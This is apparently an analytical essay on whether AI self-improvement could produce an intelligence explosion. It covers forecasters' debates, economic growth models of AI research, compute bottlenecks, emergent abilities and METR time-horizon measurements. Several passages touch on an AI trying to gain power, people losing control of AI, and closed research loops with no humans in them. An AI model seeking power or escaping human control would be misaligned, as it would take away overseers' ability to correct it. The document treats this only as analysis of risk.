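AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to follow the same pattern, making models faster and more efficient without giving them human creativity, which nobody knows how to test. At one extreme, he says, "self-improvement" could mean a model that proposes thousands of small changes to its successor's design while software keeps the ones that work. Researchers have used automated searches of that kind for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the inventiveness of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve it.

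Dwarkesh Patel was still arguing the sceptical side in August 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* quotes him wondering how an AI could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did without data from the world they worked in. Three months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

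AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023, he recalls, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is automating proofs but shows little sign of producing profound new questions. Patel replies that this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and many of the conjectures they work on matter mainly because they might inspire theories. An AI company mostly wants a method that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain it.

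Events have also weakened Narayanan's argument about creativity. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great flashes of insight that connect distant fields. Williams reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Narayanan can still say that people posed the problem, but an AI that only answers questions other people have stated precisely can evidently achieve a great deal.

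Patel (2026) answered sceptical readers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is choosing what to measure. If researchers choose badly, a system can raise its score without getting better at what they care about. Patel thinks good measures already exist. The most basic is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others are how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a model trained only on text from 1700 or earlier can work out general relativity.

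He also argues that methods developed for one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. An AI that was good only at AI research could therefore produce successors that are good at much else. Patel expects such an AI to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

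Wu also complained that Patel assumed AI would handle the data. Patel had paid for a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement in basic training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it more carefully and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

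His answer is better on data than on measurement. Designing tests is the skill Wu has in mind, and the models that METR evaluated were poor at it. Even on data, the study covers only the text that models learn from first, not the records of people at work that an AI might need to replace a lawyer or a film editor. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

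### A working loop in a slow world

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor could accept much of this and still expect no explosion in the world at large. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates a system's capability from its power to change the world. Narayanan said on a podcast that power is "a property both of the AI system and the environment" (quoted in *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, Berkman Klein Center, 2025), and people control the environment. The two call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity and the industrial revolution.

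They describe four stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage takes decades. The first factory owners to replace their steam engines with electric ones gained little. The large gains came after about forty years, when manufacturers had realised that electricity let them put power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks this last stage has not really begun for AI, even in software.

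Reliability is one practical obstacle. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, in which case a firm can safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. The usual benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately for models released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

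Other delays don't depend on how good the AI is. A new medical treatment may need trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. Driverless cars have to drive in real traffic before anyone can learn how they fail in it, and the public may not want to be part of the experiment, a point that Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. An AI cannot remove these obstacles by redesigning itself, because they lie outside it. For such reasons Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

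This argument is convincing for medicine and much of the economy, but less so for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without a clinical trial or a change in the law. The loop in which AI improves AI could run quickly inside one firm while the rest of the economy changed at its usual pace. An AI trying to gain power would also not have to wait for customers to reorganise their work.

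Narayanan and Kapoor address that last danger separately, arguing that people can control AI even if it does not share their values, and that doing so does not look especially hard. They acknowledge that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject this one. The slow spread of electricity is good evidence for the economic argument, but it is not evidence about whether people can control AI.

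Narayanan's comments in 2026 give more weight to self-improvement. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading, and Narayanan warned against treating it as evidence of an explosion. He argued that AI can take over tasks without automating the whole process, and that automating a process need not speed up progress. He expects that even if AI could do every task people can specify, people would still have to do the ill-defined work between those tasks. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control.

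He worries about what he calls "full RSI", a closed loop with no people in it, and thinks regulators should prioritise that over superintelligence or the amount of computing power. The 2025 essay was warier of intervention. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, it warned that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Their confidence therefore depends partly on people staying in the loop, and the history of electricity can't be used to predict whether they will.

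### Smarter in what sense?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, as well as from the brain, so people who use AI become more capable whenever it improves.

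Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but the prediction does not depend on one. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, however intelligence is defined, and a system that beat everyone at nearly every kind of intellectual work would be superintelligent by the ordinary definition. People can test whether such a system is possible by taking one task at a time.

The point about tools is harder to answer. If an AI should be compared with a person who has the same AI, it can hardly get far ahead. But that comparison means little once the person contributes nothing. Someone who copies a chess program's moves will play as well as the program, which doesn't show that humans have kept up with programs at chess.

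Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit of what anyone could achieve at some important tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point, because training, data and tools have improved human forecasting far beyond what evolution provided.

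Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting tournament in which even the best volunteers improved greatly in their second year. This is mild evidence against a nearby limit on forecasting ability. A large and lasting AI lead over a team of professionals would refute the prediction of such a limit, but a tie would not. Even a lead like that would establish superhuman performance in only one ability among many.

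### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In late November 2026 Patel brought together two researchers he expected to disagree. Ege Erdil, of Google DeepMind, is one of the critics who accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

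Erdil traces the difference to the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI software with a fixed supply of chips and no new data except what it generates. The gains would continue for many orders of magnitude before fading, and might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is possible, but that the evidence is too weak to make it likely. In the conversation, he gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years.

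Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to automating the whole research process, and slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and a sceptic might see that as a lasting limit. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly once AI is doing the research. He also thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. He said this to correct Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years.

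Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on a good deal. Neither thinks the gap between their probabilities is huge. Both think that even the lower probability justifies a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty on superintelligence may be needed. They differ more over how well very powerful AI would treat people, and over how reassuring it is that current models are mostly pleasant.

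A one-in-five chance within about two years is far from the older kind of scepticism. Erdil's longer forecast has also moved, though less. In an earlier interview, he told Patel that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does. His median date for full automation is now 2040.

They ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. A year without superintelligence would not settle much. If Erdil's 20% is spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, he gives superintelligence about a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, while Kokotajlo gives it roughly 50%. Someone who began the year undecided between them, and saw no superintelligence by its end, should then think Erdil's view about 64% likely to be the better one.

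## Whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself

The software-only singularity that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about requires each improvement in AI software to bring the next one sooner. When Yudkowsky wrote about returns on cognitive reinvestment in 2013, he had no measurements of AI research. Economists have since supplied a simple model and rough estimates.

### The growth model

Most researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency, S, which is the amount of AI work a company can get from a given set of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able model. The equation is:

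growth rate of S = a × E^λ × S^(−β)

Here E is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which was Thorstad's concern. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time S doubles.

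Doubling the speed of AI training takes a lot of work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. It would take about 69 such discoveries to halve the training time.

When progress is steady, the growth in effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. That means λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of S, so S grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

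If AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips, each doubling of S lets the company run twice as many artificial researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get quicker if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

If β is 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before when λ is 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long when λ is 0.7. The table shows the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

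| Doublings of S | Total gain | Years if λ = 1.2 | Years if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 30 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 7.2 | 273 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 7.7 | never |

The two cases look fairly similar at first. The second doubling takes about ten months in one and fifteen in the other, and an outsider with rough data could easily miss the difference.

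The date of the infinity in the table is a deadline by which something missing from the model must have taken over, not a forecast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. A curve heading for infinity can still describe the start of a process, as exponential curves often do for growth that later levels off. The curve might be accurate for only a few years and still cover an enormous range of capability. In the other case, efficiency still grows 32-fold in eight years and progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

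The model also leaves out any increase in the AI researchers' intelligence and counts only how many copies there are, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so where that was more effective. That seems right, provided the artificial researchers can replace human ones at everything the research requires.

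### Estimates of r

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, concluded from the history of AI software that r is probably above 1. Such estimates compare the growth in efficiency with the growth in research effort. Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much computation it takes to train a model to a given standard, and they often approximate effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field.

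Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made such estimates for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025): computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are very wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

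In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) turned these figures into a timetable. (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.) Averaging over the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of training efficiency. About 17 months after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today. On the same figures, the rate of progress would become infinite about two months later, so the model must break down before then.

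The λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally limits λ to 1 because people working at the same time get in one another's way. The estimate probably includes the effect of computing power, which grew alongside the number of researchers. If λ is cut to 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up still takes only about 23 months, instead of 17. But if rising computing power has also inflated r, the speed-up might not happen at all.

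Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Some software improvements help only when a lot of computing power is available. The transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for basic training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case they consider, a new algorithm is useless until a company has enough chips to exploit it, so a company that stopped buying chips would eventually stop making progress.

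Another reading is more favorable to the case for an explosion. Researchers may have found methods suited to huge training runs because they knew such runs were coming. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had reason to look for a different kind of improvement.

The true r could also be higher than the estimates, because most of them leave out the gains from training after the first stage and from better tools for the finished model. Counts of authors could make the estimates too high or too low, depending on which neighbouring fields they include. Economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

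Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to allow for much of this uncertainty in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guess that an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one, through software improvements alone. They call these figures guesses themselves, which is appropriate given the ranges for r.

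### The compute bottleneck

Research effort has so far meant the number of researchers, but AI research also needs chips, because it consists largely of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while experiments and other development work used the rest. The compute bottleneck is the limit that the supply of chips puts on the speed of research, however many researchers there are.

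How tight the limit is depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists often combine two inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies powers of them together. If labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K, count equally, then:

research speed = L^½ × K^½

With K fixed, each additional unit of labour increases speed by less than the one before. Multiplying labour by 100 multiplies speed by 10, and another tenfold gain in speed requires another hundredfold increase in labour.

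If experiments account for half of past progress, λ falls from 1.40 to 0.70 when only labour grows. With β close to 1, that puts the loop in the slow column of the table. Equal shares are only an illustration, and labour's share could be less than half. A company that spends efficiently should spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, and researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With an exponent of one third, 100 times the labour would make research only 4.6 times as fast.

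The other possibility is that labour and experiments are strong complements, so that each is nearly useless without the other. Set both to 1 at the start and suppose that:

research speed = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

Now 100 times the labour gives 1.98 times the speed, and a million times the labour gives barely more. The speed can't exceed twice the original unless the company also gets more computing power or learns to run experiments that use less of it.

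These formulas matter because automation would increase labour enormously. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models.

Even a loop that cannot sustain itself might therefore produce a burst of progress. In the Cobb–Douglas case with β at 1, suppose that automation multiplies labour by 100 and that efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months. Research immediately becomes ten times as fast, but each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so research returns to its old speed after about ten months. By then efficiency has grown a hundredfold, when it would otherwise have grown less than fivefold. In practice companies would automate research gradually, which would spread out the burst. Still, for the people living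 through it, the size of the initial boost could matter as much as whether r exceeds 1.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which formula is more accurate by studying how AI companies divided their research spending between staff and chips as the relative prices changed. The results were inconclusive because the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be.

If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, better software reduces the compute each experiment requires. The company can then run more experiments on the same chips, and compute becomes less of a bottleneck as the software improves. But if a useful experiment has to be, say, 1% of the size of the largest training run, a company that uses each gain in efficiency to make its largest run more ambitious has to scale up its experiments too, and can run only as many as before. In that case, according to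 Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is not possible.

Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and with more work they could probably predict it better. But methods that look good in a small experiment can work less well in a large one, and nobody knows how often this would happen to AI systems working far beyond today's scale.

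Ho and Whitfill call for experiments, because they think the existing data are too weak and the models too crude for further analysis of the same records to settle the question. A company could settle much of it by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

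The survey would probably not be precise enough. Doubling labour alone makes research 1.41 times as fast under the Cobb–Douglas formula and 1.33 times as fast under the formula for strong complements, and no manager can tell those apart by introspection. With ten times the labour, research is 3.2 times as fast under the first formula and 1.8 times as fast under the second. An experiment therefore needs a large change in labour, which is a good reason to run it with AI.

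### Generation time

In the burst described above, the first doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. The usual equations don't include such delays because each improvement in them speeds up research immediately. Ord examines what happens when improvements arrive in steps, as they would from one model to the next.

He compares this to the howl produced when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the sound grows in steps too short to notice. The length of a step is the generation time, which in AI research could be months or years.

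If the generation time never falls below some minimum, the loop can turn only a limited number of times before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite too, whatever the size of the gains. A vertical asymptote, meaning a date at which the curve reaches infinity, is then impossible. Ord proves that growth reaches one only when two conditions hold together:

- the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period;
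- the gains, added together, exceed every limit.

If each generation takes half as long as the last, growth can reach infinity in a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. The computers in Yudkowsky's early illustration do this, and Ord traces the idea to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum eventually passes any number, and large gains per generation cannot make up for that. Times of 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64, so growth reaches infinity even if every generation adds only the same fixed amount.

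This leaves room for growth that is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date, a possibility most earlier models of the loop leave out. Suppose a company finishes a new AI system every three months, and the first four are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as capable as the ones they replace, each multiple being the square of the last. After a year the total gain is about 33,000-fold. After two years it is a number with 77 digits, though no real process would continue for that long.

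In the equations without delays, growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. One example is a population of AI researchers in which each member's contribution rises with the logarithm of the population, perhaps because they benefit a little from one another's work. If the model includes a fixed delay, this kind of growth is the normal result whenever doubling the capability more than doubles the next gain.

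Falling doubling times don't always mean that growth is approaching an asymptote. In the example of the three-monthly models, the average doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then to three weeks, then to about eleven days, as it would on the way to an asymptote, but each generation still takes three months.

Ord's result offers little reassurance about the speed of an explosion, since a 33,000-fold gain in a year would be enough to overwhelm everyone. It is more useful for estimating when the acceleration might end. If each new model brings the same proportional gain as the last, progress speeds up only while the time between generations is falling. Once companies cannot shorten that time any further, progress becomes ordinary exponential growth. The time needed for training runs might set that limit. But a company can also improve a model it has already trained, or the software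 that gives the model tools, and those cycles are much shorter. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far such improvements can go.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

The figures for r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, wanted to know whether the loop could already sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power. By their reckoning it requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

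1. the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort;
2. the proportional increase in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
3. the number of points that AI gains from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year. They set the gain in points at 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing power and scores on the index, so tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

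A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%. With a return of 1, that extra effort eventually makes the algorithms another 1% more efficient, so the loop reproduces the original gain, like a uranium pile with a k of 1.

The estimate of the actual figure compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with Claude as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

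As an average for the period, 9% is more likely too high than too low. It comes from people's impressions of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated. Uplift also applies only to the work people do, and research needs chips too. But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the effect of the latest point. The researchers expect each point to have a larger effect than the last, and they don't rule out that the loop will soon be strong enough to sustain itself.

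The threshold is no more certain. Their survey of the evidence includes an estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of training, improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. Putting that into the formula raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. A figure of 9% would then be enough for the loop to be sustaining itself already. Because replacing one published estimate with another reverses the conclusion, the calculation can't support much confidence either way. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that has made total research effort grow faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

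Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's September essay as arguing that an explosion is not imminent. Naam apparently thinks the loop is five to ten times too weak, a much bigger shortfall than 1.7 times. In Cunningham's formula, that would mean an uplift of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. This range overlaps with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey, and a gain of 1.4 times would make the loop about seven times too weak. Different estimates of how much AI helps its users would therefore be enough to explain a gap as wide as the one between Naam and the economists, even if they agreed on the theory.

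A company could at least measure this. By the formula, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher on the index, made its research 15% more productive. It could give the newer model to a random half of its researchers and compare the results, although an effect of that size would be hard to detect in work as irregular as research. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last.

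Reaching the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process needs almost no computing power, the total has fallen by about half and cannot fall much further. Some improvements also have limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast where AI can help, then stalls when the parts AI has not improved begin to limit it. A spurt might also be confined to AI research and similar work that computers can check, leaving most other abilities far behind.

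AI progress could still accelerate below the threshold, because the calculation leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI even if its contribution to research is small. Cunningham and colleagues think this is self-evidently happening already at individual companies. They excluded it from their estimate partly because it is slower, since people must first build the factories that make the chips and the data centres that house them.

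## Whether recent capabilities came in jumps, and who foresaw them

If AI research goes through growth spurts, as some economists who model it expect, the spurts should show up in the test results of successive models. The thresholds Yudkowsky has in mind should show up there too, even if the decisive one is still to come. Several years of results are now available to check.

People use "jump" loosely to mean any of three things. One is a discontinuity, where a score rises well above its earlier trend. Another is a model becoming useful for work that nobody would have trusted it with before, sometimes after only a small rise in its scores. The third is a result that surprises people even though it lies on the trend, because they had not followed the trend or had not believed it.

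### Emergent abilities

The dispute over jumps in language models began when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which collected dozens of tasks on which small models did little better than guessing and larger ones did well. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly add or subtract numbers of a few digits, but performance rose steeply once the model had about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

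Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model rated the correct option highest. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for partly correct sums, GPT-3's sharp rise became smooth.

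If an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Similarly, a job with a hundred steps, all of which must go right, succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Five steps all right | A hundred steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | almost 0% |
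| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

A model that improves from 95% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks only slightly better on single steps, but on a job that requires 100 correct steps in a row, it goes from almost always failing to succeeding about nine times in ten.

Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual gains. The reply shows that a sudden gain can come from gradual improvement, which an observer with the right measurements could have followed. The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with only four of its five digits right.

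Later researchers found cases that the scoring rule doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then rose, even under scores that gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that some extra training on a task makes the rise appear in smaller models, which let them predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a factor of four gives only about seven months' notice.

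### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad tested foresight more directly. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem (by his rule, usually the sixth) in any year through 2025. He noted that there was almost no earlier trend to extend, because few people had invested in getting computers to prove theorems.

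In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano, who accepted the result.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted their views equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have moved only to about 52% in favour of Christiano's. The shift to 67% may be too big, since neither man had studied the question carefully. One commenter thought a ratio of about 1.05 to one was more reasonable.

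Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on steadily larger models. But he would learn little from it about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since theorem proving was not one. He also said he would change his mind less if the winning AI could not solve the hardest problems. This condition was met, since neither model found the right answer to the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under his rule.

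*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, explains why the medal was also weak evidence about the pace of progress in 2025. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, gave ratings of 25 or less to the five problems that the models solved and 50 to the sixth. A year earlier AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved a problem rated 40, though it solved only four of the six problems. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability would have shown. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each model had a single attempt and left no logical gap in any of the five proofs.

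The gold medal was therefore surprising by the standards of 2022, but hardly surprising to anyone who had followed the previous year's results. Before the contest, Epoch AI had warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof might reveal nothing new.

### Time horizons from 2024 to 2026

METR's time horizons provide a longer record than a single contest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled roughly every four months. Two years at the faster rate bring six doublings, which would have taken 42 months at the slower rate, so after two years AI was about a year and a half ahead of its old trend.

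The smallest jumps that AI Impacts counted equaled ten years of progress at the previous rate, so by that standard this is a change of pace, not a discontinuity. But a year and a half still matters in a field that moves this fast, because it means a horizon about six times as long as the old trend implied.

Individual forecasters both overestimated and underestimated progress. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it reasonably plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning enough to reach an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump.

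Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too low. The best model METR had measured by then was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and made 24 hours her median, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by then.

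These measurements are much less precise than they look. METR (2026) gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, evaluators can tell that it is better than the last one but not by how much.

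Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a wide interval, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from Anthropic's capabilities index that the true figure might be about 40 hours. METR could not have confirmed this, because its longest task takes 30 hours.

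If Todd is right, Mythos delivered about six months of progress in two, which puts it four months ahead of the recent trend. He thinks the most likely explanations are chance, since it is only one model, or an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not keep repeating. The same model appeared to be on trend when its results were converted to Epoch AI's index. One reader pointed out that both comparisons use the same Anthropic data, so they are not independent evidence.

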